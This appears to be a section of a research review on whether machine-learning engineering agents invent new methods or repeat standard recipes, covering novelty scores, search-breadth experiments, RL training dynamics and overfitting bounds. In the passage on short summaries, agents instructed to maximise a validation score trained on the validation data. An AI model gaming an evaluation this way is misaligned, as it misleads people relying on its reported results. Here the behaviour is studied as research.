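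AIDE with GPT-5 had an average novelty score of 1.42, compared with 0.74 for gold-medal human notebooks, 0.52 for silver and 0.29 for bronze. With Qwen3-32B, AIDE scored 0.84 and AIRA 0.80, both statistically indistinguishable from the gold medallists, so the finding that agents are more novel than people holds for only one of the two language models. As a check, the researchers also scored solutions written for a contest with a different type of data, which averaged 2.39. GPT-5's solutions scored lower than that, so they were not merely irrelevant to the task.

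Only 21% of the GPT-5 runs and 11% of the AIDE runs with Qwen3-32B earned a medal. Bhushan and colleagues conclude that agents try new approaches but can't turn them into better scores. The comparison with humans exaggerates this, because the human group contained only medal-level notebooks. Better evidence for their conclusion is that, for every agent, changes in novelty from one attempt to the next were almost unrelated to changes in score.

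A solution can also score as novel because it is a poor choice. One that feeds hand-made image features to gradient-boosted trees would get a novelty score of 0 if a retrieved notebook did the same, and a higher score otherwise. Experienced competitors avoid that approach in most image contests because a pretrained backbone does better, but Audran-Reiss and colleagues found AIDE planning to use LightGBM in image contests. Some of the measured novelty may therefore come from applying a standard recipe to the wrong kind of task. In one GPT-5 run on photographs of diseased cassava leaves, the fourth solution received the maximum novelty score of 4. The agent kept refining that approach, and its accuracy stayed the same for six attempts in a row.

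Novelty within a run fell for every agent. In AIDE's runs with Qwen3-32B, thoughts about fundamentally different approaches dropped from about 75% of the classified reasoning steps at the start to about 25% at the end. Part of the decline is built in, because both scaffolds move from drafting to refining and each new attempt has more earlier ones to differ from. Human competitors showed the same trend, so it is not evidence of a habit peculiar to agents. Among competitors with at least eight submissions, novelty fell by an average of 0.059 points per attempt, compared with 0.074 for AIDE with GPT-5 and 0.059 for AIRA.

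### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement is about wording. On the judge's scale, 1 means a human strategy with a real methodological change not found in any retrieved human solution, and 2 means a substantial difference in one major respect. An average of 1.42 is therefore roughly a human method with one notable change. Yang and colleagues would probably count many such methods as one module away from human work and call them close.

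The rules for counting novelty can't explain the rest, because the judge's rule is stricter about recombinations. The agent's method in the table is at distance 2, but each of its choices appears in at least one of the three human methods, so a judge who saw all three would give it 0. However, the judge sees only the notebooks that are most similar overall. If the search returned methods A and B but missed C, the averaging step would count as new. Common choices can therefore look novel, and the risk grows with the size of the collection.

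The human collections may also differ in how varied their methods are. A paper usually has to differ from earlier ones to be published, so 81 papers may cover a wide range of designs. Competitors copy code from one another's public notebooks. Yan and colleagues found that 23.7% of the notebook histories in their collection contained at least one version nearly identical to someone else's code. A few thousand notebooks may therefore contain fewer distinct methods than their number suggests. Strong competitors also tend to keep their notebooks private until a contest ends, so an agent's method can look novel even if a competitor used it privately.

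The number of human solutions also matters, because adding more can reduce the distance to the nearest one but never increase it. *InnoGym* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used an AI judge with only one to seven human solutions per task. Its three scaffolds got average novelty scores of 47 to 57 out of 100, and none beat the best human result on any task. Those scores would probably fall with more human solutions. Differences in language models and scaffolds add to the uncertainty. Bhushan and colleagues used only tree-search scaffolds, while five of the six agents that Yang and colleagues tested were general coding agents. The sixth, MLEvolve, was the one whose methods were far from human work.

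### How close new human methods are to old ones

Yang and colleagues show that 73.7% of agents' methods lie within one module of a human method, but they don't report how often a new human method is that close to an earlier one. If that figure were also about 70%, the agents would be behaving like ordinary researchers, whereas a figure of 10% would make the charge of imitation much stronger. The comparison with the design space can't provide this figure, because the researchers built the space from the human methods, which fit it by construction. They have already described all 327 human entries as lists of choices, so they could measure how far each one is from the nearest earlier entry.

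Even that figure would be a demanding standard, since researchers choose their own problems and need something new to publish. An engineer given the same instructions and time would be a better match for an agent told to get the best score in 24 hours.

Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Ramón Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation*, offer a rough human counterpart to the 96.8%. They used a language model to extract themes, problem areas and methods from 7,483 conference papers, and found that 99.5% of the papers could be broken down into those elements. The model could approximately reconstruct only 16.4% of the titles from the elements alone. The 99.5% is partly circular because the elements came from the same papers, but it still suggests that nearly any work, human or not, will fit a framework this broad.

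Bhushan and colleagues compare new human work with old by scoring each medal-level notebook only against notebooks posted before it. But the medal-level notebooks all appeared after their contests had closed, when the winners' methods were often public. Late notebooks are often write-ups. Yan and colleagues examined 382 notebooks that had no version from the contest period, and these appeared a median of 299 days after the deadline. On two of the ten tasks, the gold-medal notebooks had an average novelty of exactly zero, as expected if people were reproducing known solutions. GPT-5's lead over this group is therefore weak evidence that it is more inventive than people who are still competing.

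The largest body of evidence on how much people's solutions resemble one another comes from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026), which compares 61,565 public submissions to 285 Kaggle contests between 2019 and mid-2026 and includes no agents. It measures similarity in the code's wording and in its approach separately. After the release of ChatGPT, the wording became more alike, but the variety of approaches within a contest did not change significantly. Burtch suggests that people choose the method themselves and leave details such as variable names to the AI assistant. An autonomous agent chooses its own method, so agents' approaches may not be as varied as those of people working with a language model.

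## Experiments that widen or narrow the search

Agents with more varied first drafts won more medals in the counts, but they also had stronger language models. To separate the two effects, researchers have to keep the language model fixed and change how widely the agent searches.

### Narrowing the first drafts

Audran-Reiss and colleagues tested the effect of altered prompts on DeepSeek R1 in the 22 contests of MLE-bench Lite. They ran AIRA with its greedy search and with Monte Carlo tree search, and for each they compared ten runs per contest under the normal prompts with ten under the altered ones.

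The altered version changed all three ways AIRA's prompts encourage variety. It dropped the request for different solutions and the steps from minimal to advanced drafts, and it used the descriptions of earlier drafts to ask for similar ideas.

The altered prompts did make the drafts more alike. Agents used at most two types of model across their five drafts in 70% of contests, compared with 40% under the normal prompts. The medal rate fell by 6.9 percentage points with greedy search and by 8.4 points with tree search. If the greedy version started near the 45.5% medal rate that Toledo and colleagues measured with the same language model, it lost roughly one medal in seven when its drafts were narrowed.

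The experiment compares prompts that call for variety with prompts that call for similarity, so it can't show how much AIRA gains over prompts that mention neither.

### Better ideas or insurance

The share of runs that produced a valid submission fell from 98% to 92% with greedy search and to 90% with tree search. Most of that drop came from two text normalisation contests, one in English and one in Russian, where agents turn written text into the words a person would say aloud ("10 kg" becomes "ten kilograms"). The narrowed agents kept trying T5, a pretrained network that rewrites one text as another, and kept running out of time. Agents with the normal prompts sometimes tried T5 and also ran out of time, but they had other drafts to fall back on.

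Audran-Reiss and colleagues estimate that these two contests account for about half of the lost medals, which would be eight or nine medals from only 20 runs. The other 200 runs, on the remaining 20 contests, lost about as many, a drop of four or five percentage points. Chance could explain part of a drop that small, although both search methods lost medals.

Variety might help because it leads to better ideas, or only because it makes it more likely that at least one draft runs. Suppose a method has a 60% chance of running within the time limit on a given contest, and if it fails in one draft, it fails in all of them. Five drafts of that method give a 60% chance of a working solution. Drafts spread over three such methods that fail independently raise the chance to 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%, even though no method is better than another.

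The text-normalisation contests fit the insurance explanation, which the researchers give as one reason for the drop. They also suggest that variety stops an agent from spending all its time on one unproductive direction, but they say this is hard to test while agents still struggle to implement their ideas. Half of the loss came from other contests, which is consistent with this second benefit but doesn't demonstrate it.

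The altered prompts also dropped the request for a minimal first draft, which is the draft most likely to run. Some submissions may have been lost because there was no simple fallback, rather than because the drafts were similar. The researchers changed all three mechanisms together, so their results can't show which one mattered.

Fine-tuning a pretrained network such as T5 is the standard recipe for text. The agents repeated it after it had failed, as an agent limited to recipes would, but their prompts instructed them to stay close to their earlier ideas. With the normal prompts, the same language model found other solutions that worked, so whether it tried alternatives depended largely on the scaffold.

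### Changing the temperature or the source of ideas

An appendix to the same study describes an attempt to vary the drafts without rewriting the prompts. A language model picks each next word at random according to a set of probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how even those probabilities are. At temperature *T*, each probability *p*ᵢ becomes proportional to *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*). Suppose a model at *T* = 1 would name EfficientNet 90% of the time and another network 10% of the time. At 0.6, the temperature DeepSeek recommends for R1, it would name the other network only 2.5% of the time.

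Audran-Reiss and colleagues ran greedy AIRA without its three variety mechanisms at temperatures above and below 0.6. The medal rate, the rate of valid submissions, the normalised score and the percentile on the human leaderboard did not change. Only an Elo rating, which ranks agents by comparing their scores head to head, improved at higher temperatures. The researchers suspect that temperature also affects how well the model writes code, which could hide any benefit from variety. They don't report whether the drafts became more varied, so the result may only mean that temperature is a poor way to change an agent's plans.

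They recommend that future experiments use one language model for ideas and another for code. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) uses this design, letting a coding agent ask a second model for help. The researchers trained the second model, the small Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning on ten Kaggle tasks and tested the pair on 51 others. Replacing the untrained model with the trained one raised the average normalised score from 53.2 to 58.4. In another comparison, the trained model slightly outscored the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same role, by 29.8 to 28.0. Better ideas can therefore raise scores when the coding agent stays the same. The study changed the quality of the ideas, though, so it is weaker evidence on whether a wider range of them helps.

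### Broad and deep search on research code

In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied search breadth on machine learning research tasks, such as learning from few examples or defending against poisoned training data. Agents start from a working published codebase and try to improve its result. The February version compared three agents on eight tasks. The AI Scientist tests many ideas in parallel, AIDE uses tree search, and Claude Code followed instructions to refine one line of work.

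To measure diversity, the researchers used a network trained on code to turn each version of an agent's program into a vector **e**ₜ. They then took the average distance from the mean vector **ē** over *n* versions:

*D* = (1/*n*) Σₜ ‖**e**ₜ − **ē**‖

The AI Scientist, using Gemini-2.5-Pro, had the best result on four of the eight tasks. Diversity correlated positively with results on five tasks, but the researchers counted *p*-values up to 0.15 as suggestive and had only about 15 runs per task.

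The comparison also favoured the broad agent. Claude Code used a different language model and completed on average only 7% of its 100 steps. AIDE could edit only one file and completed 54% or 69% of its steps, depending on its language model. Each agent's score was its best test result over all its steps and three rounds, so an agent that finished its steps had far more chances at a high score than one that stopped after seven.

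In May, Zou and colleagues published a much better controlled version with 18 tasks and six agents. Every agent used GPT-5.4 and the same code editor, and the researchers tested only the version with the best validation result, scoring it once on hidden data. The original AI Scientist, which had won in February, finished near the bottom. Its successor, which searches a tree in four stages, came first with an average improvement of 0.193, where 1 is the full range between the worst and best possible scores. Autoresearch, which makes one change at a time and keeps it only if the score improves, did almost as well, at 0.192.

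Over 324 runs, the number of distinct kinds of solution an agent tried was not significantly associated with its final result. Agents did better when they improved early, though early improvement is partly a measure of the final result itself. They also did better when they moved far from the starting code in a few consistent directions. The effective number of directions is (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ², where λᵢ is the variance of the code vectors along direction *i*. It equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction and 10 if it spreads evenly over ten. The two leading agents had the lowest values. OpenEvolve, which keeps a population of programs, tried the largest number of distinct kinds of solution but stayed closest to the starting code.

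Autoresearch did best on tasks where small changes often helped and stopped improving where most changes failed. The researchers therefore built an agent that starts greedily and opens several branches when progress stops. It beat all six other agents, though on the same benchmark whose results had led to its design.

These findings are compatible with the results of the experiment with narrowed prompts. An agent on MLE-bench starts with no program, and one bad choice of method can leave it with nothing to submit. In FML-bench the starting code already runs, so the agent has less need for insurance. GPT-5.4 is also a much stronger coder than DeepSeek R1. If variety serves as insurance, both differences should make it matter less, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm that explanation.

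### Searching the web before drafting

A prompt that asks for variety can only draw out methods the language model already knows. The MLE-STAR scaffold, by Nam and colleagues, adds outside methods by searching the web for four recent models that suit the contest, with example code for each. The agent writes a simple script for each model, scores the scripts on held-out data and starts from the best. It then adds the others in order of score, averaging their predictions, until the score stops improving.

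The agent then refines one part of its script at a time. It disables two or three parts to see which matters most, tries four changes to that part and keeps the best change if it helps. It repeats this cycle four times. Finally, it tries several ways of combining two solutions produced in parallel.

The headline result is a rise in the medal rate from 25.8% for AIDE to 63.6% for MLE-STAR, but the two figures come from different language models. Nam and colleagues ran each setting three times on the 22 Lite contests, and their percentages correspond to these numbers of medals:

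| Agent | Language model | Medals in 66 runs | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 17 | 25.8% |
| MLE-STAR, one solution | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 25 | 37.9% |
| MLE-STAR, better of two solutions | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 28 | 42.4% |
| MLE-STAR, two solutions combined | Gemini-2.0-Flash | 29 | 43.9% |
| MLE-STAR, two solutions combined | Gemini-2.5-Pro | 42 | 63.6% |

Just over half of the rise, 19.7 of 37.8 points, came with the stronger language model. There is no AIDE run with Gemini-2.5-Pro, so the scaffold's benefit to that model is unknown. The final combination step added six points, and picking the better of two solutions would have given most of that. A plain average won as many medals as the agent's own combination methods, though fewer of them were gold.

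The remaining 12 points are the combined effect of the web search, the first merging of models, the targeted refinement and two checks. One check is for test data leaking into training, and the other is for data files the script did not use. No experiment removed the web search alone, so its share of the 12 points is unknown. The number of runs with a valid submission rose from 52 to 63 over the same step, so the eight extra medals could be due to more reliable code as much as to better models.

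On image contests, MLE-STAR's search led it to newer networks than AIDE's, and it won medals in 37% of attempts, against 26% for AIDE. That 11-point gain is smaller than the 18-point gain on the whole benchmark with the same language model, even though search should help most on image contests. The newer networks therefore don't stand out as the main cause of MLE-STAR's advantage.

The search also widens the choice of models less than one might expect, because it looks for recent, effective models for winning the contest and mostly returns whatever is currently popular for that type of data. In one case, the agent used RealMLP, a newer neural network for tables that the search had not found, only after the researchers gave it a description of the model.

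To check whether MLE-STAR was copying published solutions, Nam and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro compare the agent's final solutions with top discussion posts from seven contests. It rated all 75 pairs sufficiently different. The instructions concerned copying and pasting, so a solution that borrowed a winner's idea and rewrote the code might still have passed.

### Advice from other competitions

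Jin and colleagues controlled where the outside knowledge came from. They collected 160 Kaggle contests launched since 2020, grouped them into 12 domains by their descriptions, and held out one contest per domain for testing. They took the advice from the other 148, none of which could have drawn on a held-out contest, for example as a later edition that reused its winning code. The agents under test had no web search.

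A separate agent read the descriptions, datasets, gold-medal notebooks and write-ups of the 148 contests and wrote three kinds of notes. It wrote one note per contest on the decisions behind the winning solutions, and one per domain on practices that several contests supported. Sixteen more notes, drawn from all the domains, explain how competitors diagnosed and fixed common problems. Each piece of advice includes a condition, an action and a reason, so an agent can skip what doesn't apply.

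An agent using DeepSeek-V4-Flash then attempted each held-out contest six times, with up to 12 hours per run. With the notes, its average normalised score rose 123.9%, from 0.302 to 0.676. The average improved on all 12 contests, and the improvement was significant on 11. The normalised scale exaggerates the gain because its ends are the worst and best runs on each contest in the main comparison. On a contest about matching photographs of the same scene, the normalised score rose 681%, while the raw accuracy score rose 67%, from 21.1 to 35.2.

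The most striking case is a contest to forecast how much electricity Estonian customers with solar panels produce and use each hour. The four source contests in its domain were about Covid-19 cases, retail sales and the density of small businesses, not energy. Even so, the notes cut the average error from 228 to 64.8, and every run with them beat the best run without them.

The main difficulty in this contest is that recent measurements and customer data arrive two days late. One agent without the notes built features from measurements taken two hours before each forecast, which would not yet be available. Its validation didn't reproduce the delay and showed an error of 29, but the real error was 234. An agent with the notes used only measurements at least 48 hours old and matched customer data to the date it became available. It also predicted output per unit of installed solar capacity,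 because capacity grows over time. Its validation error was slightly higher, at 32, but its real error was 57.

Very little of this advice concerns the choice of model. The practice of checking which data will exist when the forecast is made carried over, and it is useful well beyond Kaggle. The language model could write the correct code once it had the advice, so lack of coding ability did not cause its failure without the advice. But an agent with good general judgement should have worked out the consequences of a two-day delay by itself.

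Much of the benefit came from short, general guidance. With only one kind of note, the agent scored between 0.595 and 0.611, achieving about four-fifths of the gain it got from all three. When it could open the contest and problem notes on demand, it did so in only 19 of 72 runs. In the others it relied on the domain note and one-line descriptions of the other notes, which fits the argument that good strategies for competition tasks are short.

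This is good evidence that recipes carry over between similar competitions. The source and held-out contests all came from Kaggle, and each had a fixed metric and a hidden test set. Jin and colleagues also excluded simulations and optimisation puzzles, and held out only contests whose winning solutions ran quickly. Advice on how to make validation match a hidden test set is likely to help on any task of this kind, but it may help much less when the hard part is deciding what to measure.

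The one contest without a significant gain, POG Series S01E01, came from a leftover domain of contests that didn't cluster with any others. When the agent had all the notes in its initial prompt, its average score there fell by 24%, though six runs are too few to rule out chance. On the photograph-matching contest, the notes raised the score of GPT-6.1-Sol, a stronger language model, from just below the gold-medal threshold to well above it. Its gain on POG Series was not significant, and neither language model reached the human median there, with or without the notes. One contest can't establish a pattern, but this result is what we would expect if the notes help less on tasks that are less like the ones they came from. Tasks without a fixed metric or a hidden test set differ even more, and the benchmark contains none.

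## Why training on competitions could favour a standard recipe

Jin and colleagues gave their agent better advice without changing its underlying language model. Developers can also change the model itself through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Outsiders don't know how much of this training the models of 2025 received on competition tasks, so the argument that it makes agents rely on standard recipes rests on theory and on experiments with small models.

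Training on competitions could favour a standard recipe because the model starts with habits from pretraining, the reward is a single score, failed code uses up limited time, and training reinforces whatever earned the highest average reward.

### Habits from pretraining

*Large Language Models Engineer Too Many Simple Features For Tabular Data* (2024) measures one such habit in feature engineering, which means building new columns for a table out of the existing ones. The researchers compared how often language models used each operation with how often an automatic search for the best features used it. The models relied too much on simple operations, which made their features worse.

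Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, studied how reinforcement learning affects habits like this. They pretrained small models from scratch, so they knew exactly what was in the training data. It included three collections of worked maths solutions, each in a recognisable format, two written as code and one in ordinary prose. The researchers then trained the models on school maths problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The models soon wrote nearly all their answers in one format.

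Training usually settled on the format in which the model had been most accurate, but not always. In one case, 62% of the answers at the start of training were in one code format and 28% were in a second, more accurate one, and training settled on the second. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in the pretraining data, the model started with similar proportions and the second format was still more accurate, but training settled on the first and final accuracy was lower. The amount of a method in the pretraining data can therefore determine which method training settles on, even when the rewards favour another. Public Kaggle code repeats a few recipes very often, which may give them a similar advantage.

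These models had at most a billion parameters, and the researchers tracked the format of answers, which is very different from the choice between LightGBM and a neural network. The larger models settled on prose and the smaller ones on code, so the format a model settles on depends on what it can do well. Training on easier questions also improved results on harder ones, so a model can lose variety and still gain skill that carries over.

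### A single score and a time limit

In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) train on competition tasks. A script that runs and produces valid predictions earns the grader's score, generally between −1 and 1. A script that fails gets −10, plus 0.1 for each stage it completed, such as loading the data or training the model. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* (2025) describes a similar design that stops scripts after five minutes and rescales the score to run from 0 to 1. Neither reward depends on whether the agent examined the data or had a reason for its choice of method.

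The time limit also favours code that is sure to finish, because a slow script that would have scored well gets the same penalty as a broken one. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (Tian and Yang, 2026) goes further and subtracts a penalty for every second a script runs. Each failed script gets the time penalty for the full limit as well as the −10, because otherwise a script that crashed on its first line would have had almost no time penalty and outscored every genuine attempt.

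A method's running time can also affect training when it isn't part of the reward. Many training systems run scripts in parallel and update the model as the results arrive. If the model chooses a method with probability π and the method takes Δ*t* to run, it returns about π*T*/Δ*t* results in a period *T*. If the model chooses logistic regression and a boosted ensemble equally often, but logistic regression takes 10 seconds and the ensemble takes 60, logistic regression has six times as much influence on the updates. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang correct for this by multiplying each update by the script's running time.

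The winning recipe therefore depends on the details of the reward. Without the correction, their agent drifted to logistic regression in one text contest, and Tian and Yang give an example in which penalizing time changed the choice from boosted trees to logistic regression. Nam and colleagues saw models propose logistic regression in the toxic-comment contest. That still looks like a habit from pretraining, but the inference is weaker because reinforcement learning under a tight time limit could produce the same proposal.

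### Repeating what paid on average

Standard reinforcement learning maximises the average reward over tasks and over the model's answers:

*J* = average over tasks *x*, and over answers *y* to each task, of *r*(*x*, *y*)

Training keeps favouring a method that is even slightly better on average. Suppose the model uses the recipe with probability *p* and otherwise examines the data first. The simplest update changes its preference for the recipe in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*)Δ, where Δ is the recipe's lead in average reward. As long as Δ stays positive, *p* climbs towards 1, even if Δ is small. The update is also slow when either option is rare, because *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 but about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99. If examining the data first began to earn more, a model that pretraining or early rewards had pushed to 99% would therefore start to move away from the recipe about 25 times more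 slowly than a model at 50%. Tian and Yang describe the same weakness in the standard update, which gives a weak signal for good but rare actions.

Several studies of language models report this narrowing outside machine learning tasks. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes models that concentrate on a few high-reward responses and drop others that are just as good. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that sampled answers grew steadily more alike during training, and that high-reward examples concentrated the model's choices more than low-reward ones did. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the narrowing to the goal of maximising average reward rather than to a particular algorithm, and *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) also concludes that it doesn't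 depend on the algorithm.

Developers can slow the narrowing by penalizing a model for moving too far from the original. When Zhao, Meterez and colleagues raised that penalty, their model kept some answers in a second format and was about as accurate as before.

An agent that settles on one method for each task could still use different methods for different tasks, as the first invented agent did in the discussion of architecture entropy. The average reward becomes a problem when the model responds in the same way to tasks that need different methods.

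### A worked example

The table compares three invented agents. The first always uses the standard recipe. The second always examines the data before choosing a method, which leaves less time for tuning, so it does slightly worse on typical tasks. The third can tell the two kinds of task apart and uses the better approach on each.

| Agent | Typical task | Atypical task | Average, 5% atypical | Average, 20% atypical |
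|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always uses the recipe | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Always examines the data first | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Tells the tasks apart | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.66 |

If *q* is the share of atypical tasks in training, the recipe averages 0.70 − 0.60*q* and examining the data averages 0.65 − 0.15*q*. The averages are equal when 0.05 = 0.45*q*, or *q* = 1/9 (about 11%). Below that share, training favours the recipe, even though on atypical tasks it scores only a fifth as much as examining the data does. In general, if examining the data scores *L* lower on typical tasks and *G* higher on atypical ones, the break-even share is *L*/(*L* + *G*).

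The 11% depends on the invented scores, and realistic rewards could push it much higher, partly because they penalise failed code. Suppose the recipe crashes in 2% of attempts and examining the data crashes in 5%, with each crash scoring −10. On typical tasks, the recipe then averages 0.49 and examining the data averages 0.12. On atypical tasks, the averages are −0.10 and −0.03. The break-even share of atypical tasks rises from 11% to 83%, because the penalty for three extra crashes per hundred attempts cancels most of what examining the data gains on those tasks.

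The reward scale also matters. *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement* lists a reward scale for two contests, and both use the area under the ROC curve, on a scale from 0 to 1. Random guessing scores about 0.5 on this measure, so a recipe that does no better than chance still gets about half the maximum reward. If the recipe scored 0.45 on atypical tasks instead of 0.10, the gain from examining the data would shrink to 0.05 and the break-even share would be 50%.

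Some training methods also discard the size of the difference in scores. GRPO, a common method, has the model attempt each task several times, then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation (Liu, Guan and colleagues, 2026, *Paying Less Generalization Tax*). If scores had no random variation, a loss of 0.05 on a typical task would move the model as much as a gain of 0.40 on an atypical one, so the recipe would win whenever most tasks were typical. Random variation lowers the break-even share of atypical tasks from 50% back towards 11%.

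### When an agent could learn to tell the tasks apart

The third agent in the table beats the other two on any mix of tasks, so average reward favours general skill most, provided that training can find it. Training can do so only if the training set contains atypical tasks. If 5% of a large pool are atypical and developers draw ten tasks at random, the chance of drawing no atypical task is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The selection rules for MLE-bench favour routine contests, so a pool built on similar rules probably contains few atypical tasks.

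The agent also needs a reliable sign that a task is atypical. Suppose it normally uses the recipe and examines the data only when it sees the sign. In the example, this beats always using the recipe if the sign is more than (1 − *q*)/(8*q*) times as common on atypical tasks as on typical ones. With 5% atypical tasks, the ratio must exceed 2.4. With 1%, it must exceed 12, because typical tasks are then so common that even a low rate of false alarms cancels the gain.

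The contest description can include a sign that the standard recipe is unsuitable, as it did for the Jigsaw contest with unseen rules. A model that reads text well could learn to use such statements from fairly few examples. Other signs appear only in the data or in a poor result, and a poor result is hard to recognise because a validation score of 0.60 may be excellent on one contest and worthless on another. Sometimes there is no warning, as in the Estonian electricity contest, where the flawed solution looked good in the agent's own validation.

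The agent also needs a chance to act on the sign. Yang, He-Yueya and Liang focus on a setting where the model writes a complete solution in one go, though in half of the training attempts it revises an earlier solution after seeing the output. A model that writes a whole script before seeing any rows can't look at the data before choosing its approach. Training over many steps lets the agent print a sample of the data first, but makes it harder to work out which step led to the reward.

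For reinforcement learning to teach an agent to examine the data, examining it must also raise the agent's score while the agent is still unskilled. In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) put the results of a small data analysis directly into the context of agents running GPT-5-mini on tabular tasks, and the agents tended to ignore them. For an agent like that, examining the data would lower its score from 0.70 to 0.65 on typical tasks and leave it at about 0.10 on atypical ones. Reinforcement learning would teach it to stop examining the data, even though that examination is the first step of the skill it lacks.

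### The case that short strategies do not overfit

A serious argument against this worry is that most gains on reused benchmarks hold up when researchers collect fresh test data. People have worked on the same benchmarks for years, trying method after method and keeping what scores best, which in theory should produce methods that fit the quirks of one test set. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest that the gains hold up because successful strategies are short. Another expert may need only a type of network, an optimiser and a few settings to reproduce one, and such a short description can hold little information about the quirks of one dataset.

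They tested this with agents running Claude Opus on eight datasets: census records, synthetic gene data, sentiment in short texts, two image classification tasks, image generation, language modelling, and predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. An explorer agent improved a training script for up to several hundred rounds, receiving a validation score each time. Whenever it set a new best score, a compressor agent read the full record and wrote a summary of at most 64 or 32 tokens, where a token is a word or part of a word. A fresh reproducer agent then received the summary and the training data. It had no access to the validation data or the explorer's code, and was told not to do any tuning.

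With a 32-token summary, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's score, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. The three failures were on the two image classification tasks. On the language-modelling task, the researchers shortened the summary further and ran five reproducers at each length. Performance held at 16 tokens, even though the explorer's strategy had about 30 non-default choices. It fell sharply at 8 tokens, when the summary no longer had room for the batch size, the width of one kind of layer and a normalisation step.

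The 5% margin is generous on some datasets. On the sentiment task, a reproducer given a blank summary reached 91.1% accuracy, compared with a best result of 94.3% under the one-bit feedback described below. On the census data, the figures were 79.2% and 81.9%. Both relative gaps are under 5%, so a blank summary would probably have passed on these two datasets, which supply 8 of the 41 checkpoints. The evidence is much stronger on the gene data, where a blank summary gave 61.8% and the one-bit search reached 74.9%, and on language modelling, where the drop at 8 tokens shows that the summary carried important information.

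In a second experiment, the explorer learned only whether each new submission had beaten its best so far. On all eight datasets, it matched or slightly exceeded the held-out performance of the version that saw full scores. This suggests that the agents mostly chose between strategies that differed enough for a yes or no to be sufficient, and had little use for the precise scores that make overfitting easier.

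The researchers also tried to make their explanation fail by giving explorers the validation examples and telling them to maximise the validation score. The agents began to train on the validation data, and at 38 of 102 checkpoints their validation score was more than 10% better than their score on held-out data. Reproducers with 128-token summaries could not match the validation score at any of those 38 checkpoints, or at 6 of the other 64. So compression detects blatant cheating well, but this test doesn't cover the subtler overfitting that comes from using a noisy score to select among hundreds of models trained without the validation data.

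### What the bound guarantees

The argument has a mathematical version. Take one model, chosen without looking at the validation set, and measure its error rate on *n* validation examples. The probability that the measured rate differs from the true one by more than ε is at most 2·exp(−2*n*ε²). If an agent can end up with any of *M* models, and those possibilities are fixed in advance, the probability that at least one of them misleads is at most *M* times larger. Setting this total to δ and solving for ε gives the description-length bound:

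ε = √( ln(2*M*/δ) / (2*n*) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured error of whichever model the agent chooses is within ε of its true error. A short description makes *M* small, which in turn makes ε small.

There are at most *M* = *V*^(*B*+1) possible summaries of up to *B* tokens from a vocabulary of size *V*. For 32 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, ln *M* is 33 × 11.5, or about 380. With 5,000 validation examples and δ = 0.05, ε is √(384/10,000), or about 0.196.

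For the one-bit test, Bertran and colleagues allow 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, and divide δ equally among the seven. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 submissions.

| Information from the validation set | Possible outcomes *M* | Allowed error, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 32-token summary | 100,000³³ | 19.6 points |
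| 16-token summary | 100,000¹⁷ | 14.1 points |
| One-bit feedback, first improvement | 1 | 2.4 points |
| One-bit feedback, seventh improvement | 14 million | 4.7 points |

An allowance of 20 points is too loose to be useful on competition tasks, where medals often depend on much smaller margins. The bound is loose partly because it counts every string of tokens, including nonsense, but it would still allow 12.5 points if each token came from only 100 plausible options. The bound for summaries also applies to the reproducer's model and gives no guarantee for the explorer's.

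The evidence from short summaries is experimental, and only the one-bit test has a useful guarantee. A sharper formula for classification tasks narrows the test's margins to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five datasets where it applies. The researchers measured gaps of 0.0 to 1.9 points between validation and held-out data.

### New data and new kinds of problem

The true error in the bound is the average error on new examples from the same source as the validation set, which for the census task means more people from the same survey. The result is therefore good evidence that an agent's strategy will work on new data from the same problem, but it is no evidence of how the strategy will do on a different problem.

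An agent that always applies the standard recipe for the type of data would pass these tests easily. It uses no information from the validation set, so it can't overfit to it. On an atypical task in the worked example, its validation and test scores would both be about 0.10, so the estimate would be accurate even though the solution was bad.

The summaries are also short partly because the recipes are familiar. One 64-token summary for the sentiment task described fine-tuning DistilBERT, a small pretrained text network, with ordinary settings. This standard recipe for text fits into a few words because the reproducer learned the rest in pretraining. An unusual method would need a longer explanation. The researchers gave most training runs only five to ten minutes, which also discouraged elaborate strategies. We would therefore expect short summaries both from an agent that knows which methods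 work and from one that knows only the recipes.

The same formula can apply to tasks instead of examples. If training chooses between only two approaches, using the recipe or examining the data, then *M* is 2. With 75 contests drawn at random from a pool, the formula allows an error of 0.17 in each approach's average score. The two averages differ by only about 0.03 when 5% of tasks are atypical, so 75 contests might not settle which approach is better even for other contests from the same pool, however many rows of data each one contains. The formula does not cover tasks from outside the pool.

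*Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) distinguishes adding tasks under fixed rules from building environments with different rules. A hundred more Kaggle contests would mostly add tasks under fixed rules, since they would all share the competition format.

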